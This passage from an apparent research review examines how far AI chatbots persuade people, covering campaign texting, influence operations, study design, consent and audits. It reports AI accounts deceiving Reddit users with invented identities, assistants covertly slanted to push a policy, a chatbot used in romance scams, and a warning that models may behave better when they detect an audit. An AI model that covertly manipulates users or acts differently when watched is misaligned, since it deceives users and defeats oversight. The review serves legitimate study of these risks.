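| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Here, a "persuaded voter" means one additional person who supports a policy about a month later, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote.

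The chatbot looks cheaper than the advertisement only because Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to 1% and left the chatbot's at 100%. With the experts' median of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Even with the 1% figure, Google's prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views would bring the cost down to between $5 and $16.

At $50 per thousand views, a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view. To be cheaper overall, the chatbot would have to keep a share of its survey effect at least 48 times as large as the share the advertisement keeps. That is a very large difference, though some difference is reasonable because a person who types replies is paying attention. In 29 of the 102 conversations that followed the $1 offer, the user wrote only one message. Chen and colleagues also found that people on Prolific engaged more than people from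 Meta, and acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbot's effect.

They consider advertisements much easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the $1 offer and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If that rate held for 130 million adults, the offer would lead to 1.1 million conversations and win 57,000 supporters. They expect a month of YouTube advertisements reaching 42 million people to win fewer, 21,000, which seems to contradict their point about scale. But the 21,000 also depends on the 1% assumption, and would be 294,000 at the experts' median.

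### Chatbots in campaign texts

Some campaigns tried using AI chatbots to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite being, in his words, "personally pretty against AI".

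One supplier is Convos, which sends mass texts in the hope of starting conversations that win support for a candidate, according to Deseret News (2026). Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI in the first message. Disclosure makes the persuasion fairly overt, as in most laboratory studies, but recipients can ignore the text.

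*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a CBS News report on a campaign that used AI to text voters. Of the voters targeted, 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sends such texts, gives the same range in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, but for people who exchange ten or more texts, which is probably a less demanding standard than an hour of engagement.

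Santalucia also puts the reply rate higher, at 5–10% of people. His firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. Both figures could be right if each person received several texts, or if many replies were too short for the firm to count as conversations.

Automated campaign calls, like AI texts, get a low response. In 2024, congressional candidate Matt Diemer had an AI voice called Ashley phone voters. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) reports that under 10% of people answer automated campaign calls, whether the voice is human or AI, and that most of those who answered Diemer's calls hung up within seconds.

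The reply rate puts a limit on what texting can achieve. Suppose that a campaign texts a million voters and that everyone who replies is as persuadable as Chen and colleagues assumed:

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.05 = 850 people persuaded

If only the 10–20% who keep talking are persuaded, the total is between 85 and 170. Even 850 may be too high, because voters tend to have firmer opinions about candidates than about college fees, and many who reply may be committed supporters or people who want an argument. Reply rates also don't show whether anyone changed their mind; measuring that would require a control group.

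Felix Simon calls this the attention bottleneck. It did not apply to Velez and colleagues' assistant, which argued its side to 44% of the covert group over eight weeks of paid use.

### Influence operations

Covert influence operations try to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI publishes reports on operations it catches among ChatGPT's users, and rates many of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's content has spread. A rating of 2 means the operation was active on several platforms but its content didn't reach real communities, and a 4 means the content reached mainstream media.

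In its first such report, in 2024, OpenAI rated none of five operations above 2. The results in 2026 were more varied:

| Report | Operation | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Campaign about an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Few reactions on social media, some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| February | Russian-linked articles about African politics | Few followers on social media, articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
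| June | Two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| August | Russian campaign promoting a supposed think tank | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| October | Iranian campaign with fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| October | Russian campaign in Latin America | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

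The June and August ratings are from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes the October campaigns as the first that OpenAI has considered high-impact. The rating of 5 stands out, although OpenAI had already given two low 4s in February.

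The Russian campaign in Latin America ran a fake research centre whose local staff apparently did not know who employed them. It also spread fabricated audio, including a clip released during protests in Bolivia in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one of the outlets that published them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though the operation's own social media comments attracted little attention.

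AI-written arguments do not seem to have been decisive in either campaign. The Russian centre's employees wrote much of its material, and OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The operators also used ChatGPT for office work, such as updates for their bosses (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

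An example from February suggests that distribution matters more than wording. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) traces six posts on X to a single prompt. One post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57.

The Breakout Scale measures spread, so a high rating does not show that anyone changed their mind. For example, a government may deny a rumour that few people believed. In addition, OpenAI mainly sees the part of an operation that runs through ChatGPT. The February report describes a Chinese programme that had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and also ran AI models on its own equipment. The operations that OpenAI catches may therefore be less successful than those it misses.

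The same report describes a case much closer to conversational persuasion. Scammers, very likely in Cambodia, used social media advertisements to lead Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist at a dating agency. Human operators then used ChatGPT and automated replies to build trust and ask for larger and larger payments. OpenAI estimates that the ring probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but could not verify the scammers' own records. The case shows that an operation that uses AI in its conversations can get strangers to act against their own interests. It does not show how many victims the chatbot added, because people ran such scams long before AI.

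### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view, which researchers can use to measure persuasion. The Zurich team had GPT-4o write replies and posted them from anonymous accounts without telling members that they were in an experiment.

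*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. This percentile ranks the accounts against other users and does not measure how often they succeeded. If most human replies fail to change minds, an account can rank near the top and still fail most of the time.

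The experiment provoked a backlash, and the researchers abandoned it. Members had not consented, and the AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The false identities also make the result hard to interpret, because readers may have given weight to what seemed to be personal experience rather than to the argument.

Linch thinks the deception is a reason to take the experiment more seriously, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. The deception made the experiment more realistic than most laboratory studies, and members were also unpaid and chose whether to reply. But people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to challenge a specific opinion, and the forum expects them to acknowledge good arguments. Persuaders there have an opening and an attentive reader, which somebody who wants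 help with an email to a landlord hasn't offered. A delta also shows only that someone publicly conceded at the time, not whether they still held the new view a month later.

### Two readings of the evidence

Tadepalli argues that study results do not carry over to the real world. He reasons that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible, and he can't find any. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Few voters replied to campaign chatbots. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four percentage points in key races, but if Republican persuasion late in the campaign had been effective, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

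He also cites the failure of influence operations, but his evidence is OpenAI's first report, from 2024. The two campaigns of October 2026 spread much further, so that part of his argument is out of date. The newer cases are still little evidence that AI arguments persuade the public, because the operators relied on forged audio, unwitting employees and placement in the news.

Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments volunteer their attention, probably hold weak views on the issue, and treat the AI as a trusted source. Audiences outside experiments don't reliably do any of these things. In his subtitle, he writes that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

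Linch places current AI systems "somewhere between the median human level and median professional human level" at persuasion. He defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships, directing attention, mass persuasion and deception as well as winning arguments. He accepts that AI beats professionals in the laboratory, but gives more weight to his overall impression that AI persuasion has had limited effects in the world.

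He also thinks that experiments may miss some of what the models can do, because academic studies often test models that are months or years old and ethical rules restrict the methods. He compares the Reddit result, at the 98th percentile, with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. The gap is weak evidence of hidden ability, because the contractors judged how good the arguments were, while Reddit users reported changing their minds, and the Reddit accounts also invented identities. Lying does not always help, though, since a model that researchers told to make up facts in the 2025 British experiments was no more persuasive.

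Tadepalli and Linch therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both think laboratory results overstate AI's present influence. They differ mainly in what they are estimating. Tadepalli looks for effects on the public, whereas Linch tries to judge AI's ability to persuade, which could be high even if few people have used it well.

### What election results can reveal

The lack of a visible swing in the midterms is weak evidence about chatbots. Nearly all of the money in Tadepalli's example went to advertisements, not conversations. An AI-generated video may persuade no better or worse than one from an ordinary studio, but cost the campaign less to make. Conversational AI was a much smaller effort. By the time of WNYC's report, Convos had reached only about half of its target of 100 campaigns for the year.

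The Republican defeat also does not show that the advertisements failed. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and a party that expects to lose has good reason to spend heavily. The Democrats' ordinary advertisements, canvassers and news coverage could have offset any gain.

Polls are a poor instrument for this purpose. If an advertisement changed someone's mind in September, an October poll would already include that change, so Republicans would do no better than their polls. Only persuasion after the last polls could produce the swing Tadepalli looks for, and it would have to be large enough to stand out from ordinary polling errors. With a 1.7% reply rate and a 5-point effect on those who reply, a text campaign would shift its targets by an average of:

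0.017 × 5 = 0.085 percentage points

That is about a fiftieth of the four-point polling miss. A rough calculation for the advertisements gives a larger number. At Chen and colleagues' $100 per persuaded voter, $187 million would persuade 1.87 million people, about 1.7 million of them to the Republican side and 0.2 million to the Democratic side. If 100 million people voted, the Republican vote share would rise by a net 1.5 percentage points. This estimate is probably much too high, because the $100 figure comes from opinions about a policy, and party loyalties are harder to change. A four-point polling error in the other direction could hide even an effect that large.

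The election results are evidence against very large effects on the whole electorate. If AI campaigning had moved most voters by anything like the 9.4 points that chatbots achieved in the British experiments, the side using more of it should have had a large advantage. But the experiments gave no reason to expect an effect that large across the electorate, because they measured the effect only on people who talked with a chatbot.

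Tadepalli's explanation, that AI can't make people listen, fits the text campaigns well but explains only part of what Velez and colleagues found, because even people who encountered their assistant's arguments moved only about a fifth as far as people in the overt conversation. And if a company quietly slanted an assistant that millions of people already use, there would be no advertising budget or reply rate for outsiders to examine. The lack of visible campaigns of that kind is therefore much weaker evidence that nobody is attempting them than the low reply rates are that texting strangers works poorly.

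## How to build a study that would settle it

To find out whether laboratory results predict everyday influence, researchers need to know how often a persuasive message reaches users, how much it changes their views, and how much of that change lasts. A survey experiment usually measures only the initial change, but a longitudinal field study can measure all three in the same people. Researchers can also use such a study to correct bad guesses about exposure, such as the one Velez and colleagues made.

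### Reasons not to rely on field studies alone

Field studies are expensive. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, and 2,566 people answered the final questionnaire, about one for every 1,900 invitations. During the eight weeks, a participant could earn about $56: $32 for using the assistant, $14 for weekly surveys and $10 for the final questionnaire. Paying all 3,160 participants would cost as much as $177,000, not counting the earlier tasks, the platform and the models.

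Field experiments are also slow. The first participants enrolled on 22 June 2026 and the paper is dated 25 November. Five months is quick for a field experiment, but AI companies can release several models in that time. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly, so governments must either act on weak evidence or wait while harm may be occurring.

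Researchers could reduce the delay by keeping one platform open, enrolling a new group every few months and randomly assigning people to old and new models. They could also replay stored conversations with each new model to see how often it would raise an issue. A replay takes only days but can't show how users would respond.

The ethical problem is harder to solve. A realistic study has to try to change people's political views without telling them when it is happening, and it has to collect weeks of their private conversations. Researchers handled this badly in the Reddit experiment, where they deceived people who had never agreed to take part. Velez and colleagues obtained consent and used software that alerted them to unsafe conversations. In their social media experiment, they also told the assistant to stop arguing if a user seemed distressed.

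### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise either what a chatbot does or who uses it. Randomising its behaviour isolates the effect of deliberate persuasion. However, researchers must control the chatbot's instructions, which requires their own platform or a company's cooperation.

Researchers could randomise use by giving some people a free subscription to a commercial chatbot. The comparison would include unintended influence, such as the effect of a chatbot that keeps agreeing with its user. But many people in both groups would use chatbots even without the offer. If the offer raised the share of regular users from 50% to 70%, the average difference between the groups would be a fifth of the effect of regular use. Detecting that difference would take 25 times as many people as it would if everyone given a subscription, and nobody else, used a chatbot regularly.

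Randomising behaviour is therefore the better way to test whether laboratory persuasion carries over. A study of one issue could have four groups:

| Group | What the assistant does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Helps as usual | Shows how opinion changes without persuasion |
| Single remark | Covertly argues its side at one opening | Measures the effect of a passing remark |
| Repeated remarks | Covertly argues its side at every good opening | Tests whether remarks add up |
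| Overt | Has one open conversation about the issue | Provides a laboratory benchmark |

Without the overt group, a small covert effect could just mean that the model argued badly. Timing matters too, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the overt conversation within minutes, whereas some covert remarks were weeks old by the time their effect was measured. Spreading the overt conversations over the whole study and measuring everyone on the same dates would make the delays more similar.

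The instructions need testing before the study starts. With the first draft that Velez and colleagues tried, the assistant raised basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when it favoured the policy and 2 of 40 when it opposed it. They reduced this gap in tests, but it reappeared in real use. In the first week, 29% of people with the favourable assistant encountered the topic, compared with 16% of those with the opposing one. A week or two of live testing on separate volunteers would probably have revealed the gap.

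### Recording exposure

Chat logs show who encountered an argument, but they don't show who in the control group would have encountered it with the persuasive assistant. Researchers could find out by having the platform draft two replies to every message, one with the persuasive instruction and one without. If the persuasive draft raises the issue, the platform records an opening. People in the treatment group then see that draft, while people in the control group see the ordinary reply.

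The researchers could then compare only people who had at least one such opening, because the software would identify openings in the same way in both groups. People without an opening would no longer dilute the result. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers would need to define the groups by each person's first opening, since an early remark could affect what someone discusses later. To estimate the effect on the whole population, they would still need the share of all users who had an opening.

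The logs should also record how long each remark was, whether the user replied to it and whether anyone in the control group heard the same case, which would contaminate the comparison. In the eight-week study, only about 1% of the control group had a conversation in which the assistant argued the side it would have argued in the covert group.

### Measuring opinions and actions

Frequent surveys can show whether an effect grows or fades, but a weekly question about basic income may itself prompt people to think about the policy or make them suspicious when the assistant mentions it. Velez and colleagues also asked about other policies, which helps hide the study's purpose. Researchers could also survey a random half of participants every week and the other half only at the start and end. If both halves showed the same effect, the weekly questions probably had little influence on the result.

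Studying several issues would show whether results for basic income hold for subjects on which people have firmer views. The software could choose at random which issues each user's assistant argues about and leave the rest as comparisons. This would also make the estimate of the average effect more precise, because each person would provide several measurements. But an argument for basic income might also make someone keener on other welfare policies. To detect such spillovers, researchers should give some users an assistant that doesn't argue about any of the issues.

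A study should measure actions separately from opinions, since chatbots can affect actions without changing many opinions. It could ask participants to sign real petitions or donate money some days after a conversation, rather than immediately afterward. Researchers who recruit from voter files, as Velez and colleagues did, can also check whether participants voted, but not whom they voted for.

Small changes in yes-or-no actions are hard to detect, however. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% would take about 39,000 people per group if the researchers had no other information about them. In the imagined vote on basic income, the eight-week study could reliably detect a covert effect only if it were about 4 percentage points or more.

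The study should include a follow-up after its end-of-study survey. Velez and colleagues cancelled theirs, but it would still have been useful for the overt group. That comparison could reliably detect effects of about 0.08 SD, and the overt effect remaining after a month was probably well above that. Researchers could avoid such a cancellation by committing money to the follow-up before they see any results.

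### How many people the study needs

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and count a result as detected if it is statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. For two equal groups and an effect in SD units, the sample size is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the covert effect of 0.034 SD, the formula gives:

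2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.034² ≈ 13,600 people per group

That many people must answer the final questionnaire. If 81% do, as in the eight-week study, about 33,500 people would have to start. At the same rates of pay and recruitment, the payments could reach $1.9 million and the researchers would have to send about 53 million invitations. The three states where Velez and colleagues recruited have only 12.1 million registered voters with a usable email address.

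A study needs far fewer people if it measures their opinions beforehand. Most of the variation in people's final ratings comes from differences that existed before the study, and researchers can remove the part that earlier answers predict. Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measurements of each person's view of basic income. Adjusting for these and other baseline data cut the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from chance, from about 0.040 to 0.018 SD. Without the baseline data, the researchers would have needed about five times as many people for the same precision.

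Even so, the study was too small to detect its own estimated effect reliably:

smallest reliably detectable effect = 2.8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.05 SD

If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical study would detect it in a two-sided test only about half the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 2,800 people per group, or 5,600 in total, a little over twice the number who answered the final questionnaire. A study with more than two groups would need more people.

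The required sample depends heavily on exposure. If only half as many people encounter the message, the average effect halves. Because the formula squares the effect, the study then needs four times as many people. The table assumes that the message moves those who encounter it by 0.068 SD, as Velez and colleagues estimated, and that baseline data help as much as they did in that study:

| Share exposed | Average effect | People per group without baseline data | People per group with baseline data |
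|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.068 SD | 3,400 | 700 |
| 50% | 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 2,800 |
| 25% | 0.017 SD | 54,000 | 11,000 |
| 5% | 0.0034 SD | 1.4 million | 280,000 |

An issue that rarely comes up, such as abortion, might be closer to the bottom row. Only a large AI company could run a study of that size in the usual way.

Drafting two replies to each message would greatly reduce the number of people needed. If 5% of participants had an opening that the assistant would have used, the researchers would have to recruit about 14,000 people per group, instead of 280,000, to find the 700 they need. That is still a large study, but a well-funded university team could attempt it.

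### Consent and warnings

A consent form that mentions persuasion warns participants, and some warnings make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand tested a warning in two experiments. GPT-4.1 argued about housing in one, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the other. By their main estimate, the warning roughly halved the change in attitudes.

The true reduction could be smaller than a half. On average, people without a warning moved by about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warnings reduced the change by about 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The averages give the two experiments different weights, so a quarter is not a better estimate than a half, but the difference shows that the percentage depends on how researchers combine the results. No group had a neutral chat, so some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion.

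The warnings about political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested also made participants less likely to change their minds completely. Without a warning, 34% of participants completely abandoned the economic misconception they had discussed with ChatGPT, compared with 22% of those who read the strongest warning. A milder warning, without the claims about the head of OpenAI, reduced the average change by 23%, almost as much as the strongest one (28%).

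A general message had no detectable effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked. The difference in wording may explain the difference in results, because people may resist more when they suspect that someone is trying to persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison described a bias that has no political direction and that AI companies try to correct, which sounds like a technical flaw. Orchinik and Rand told people that someone might be using the model to manipulate them.

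Orchinik and Rand's experiment found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but the strongest message in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment lowered it by 0.10 SD and made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. A field study would have to track changes in both trust and willingness, because people who lose trust may use the assistant less and so encounter fewer arguments.

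Results could also change if chatbots become more politically controversial. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's political bias. If politicians persuade voters that a chatbot favors the other side, it may become less persuasive than earlier experiments suggest. A news story about the chatbot's bias could have the same effect if it came out during a field study.

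Leaving out consent would be unethical, even though it would avoid warning participants. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that the assistant's behaviour may vary, that it may try to influence their opinions and that the researchers will explain everything afterwards. The consent form would not name the issue or the dates. The researchers could show a random half of participants a reminder during the study. If the reminder made little difference, the original consent form probably did not distort the results much. If the reminder halved the effect, the researchers would need four times as many people to detect persuasion among those who saw it.

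### What developers and regulators test

Some AI companies test their models for persuasion or manipulation, but these tests resemble survey experiments more than everyday use. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a test in which researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to a model with explicit or non-explicit steering. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again, record behaviour and tell participants what happened. They examine both efficacy (how well the model changes minds) and propensity (how often it tries to manipulate).

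Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. It told Axios that it was tracking the capability with a new set of tests (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the level of concern as an ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model". That wording allows for influence over many conversations, but Google does not specify how long a test should last or how to measure exposure. Google assesses a new model's capabilities before its first public release and monitors the model afterwards. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory.

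OpenAI relies more on monitoring. In April 2025, it announced that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse, rather than through its Preparedness Framework, its main system for managing severe risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from the list of risks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

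Regulation has since brought the subject back. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers harmful manipulation, including election interference. OpenAI sets out three levels of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

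This makes sense because exposure depends on how people use a product. But OpenAI's examples concern influence operations and other organised campaigns. Monitoring customers for misuse might not reveal a slant the company itself had introduced. OpenAI also does not commit to measuring how often persuasive content reaches ordinary users or how long its effects last.

Anthropic's counts of political conversations with Claude, described earlier, are closer to a measure of exposure. They show how often users raise politics, but not how often Claude's answers favour one side or change anyone's mind.

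Outside the United States, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measured how far models could shift opinions through dialogue, including the opinions of other models. It placed most of the 18 models it assessed in a "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. Like a survey experiment, this test covers only conversations that have already begun.

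### Audits of chatbot answers

Audits are much cheaper than field studies. Auditors send a chatbot a fixed set of messages, check the answers for slant and repeat the exercise after each update. Suppose that a chatbot covertly raises a policy in 3.4% of conversations, as in the eight-week study. If auditors sent it messages typical of ordinary users, the chance of seeing at least one mention in 87 conversations would be:

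1 − (1 − 0.034)⁸⁷ ≈ 0.95

A single mention could be innocent, so researchers would need to compare the rate of mentions with that of an earlier version or another chatbot. If the normal rate were 1%, they could reliably detect the difference with about 600 conversations from each. A program could run these in an afternoon.

Auditors can also test whether models will attempt to persuade. The research organisation FAR.AI measures how often they do so when asked to argue for controversial or harmful positions. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models almost always made the attempt on controversial and conspiratorial topics. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT and Claude models have since improved and Gemini has worsened. Researchers can repeat such a test for every new model, which would be impractical with an eight-week experiment.

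But an audit can miss persuasion. Auditors must guess which subjects to check, and a company could slant answers only for users in one state or with a certain history. Test accounts also lack the months of personal conversation that an assistant may use to choose its arguments. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave better for an auditor. People could help by donating their chat logs, though volunteers may not be typical users and would give up some privacy.

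Even a clear slant in a chatbot's answers may not persuade anyone. Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect from models that were not instructed to take a side. Audits can reveal a change in a chatbot's answers, and experiments can then test whether that change affects people's views.

### Learning why people resist

Some communication researchers think the field relies too heavily on randomised trials. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that most experimenters treat the chatbot as if it gave everyone the same message, although every conversation develops differently and users have different ideas about what the chatbot is. One person may think it draws on all human knowledge, while another may think it follows a company's script.

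Wardle and colleagues recommend asking people before the conversation how they think a chatbot works, and combining trials with close reading of transcripts. They cite transcripts from Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories, in which some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Before-and-after ratings would show that this person had not changed their mind, but would not explain why.

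Transcripts can't replace random assignment, because people who call a chatbot naive may have been hard to persuade anyway. But they could help explain why the covert remarks in the eight-week study had so little effect on people who encountered them, which the study left unanswered. Researchers could also interview a sample of users soon after a remark and ask what they remembered of the answer. Users who had skipped the remark, accepted it for a day or dismissed it as company propaganda would all have similar final ratings, but they might respond differently to a more prominent remark. It might persuade those who had skipped the first one, but it would probably annoy those who had already dismissed it.

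Researchers should interview only a random part of the sample, since asking about a remark draws attention to it. They would also need to protect the transcripts. Wardle and colleagues warn that large collections of transcripts contain personal disclosures, and they call for shared rules on their use. Eight weeks of someone's questions about money, health and family would reveal far more than one conversation about a conspiracy theory, and removing names might not hide who wrote them.
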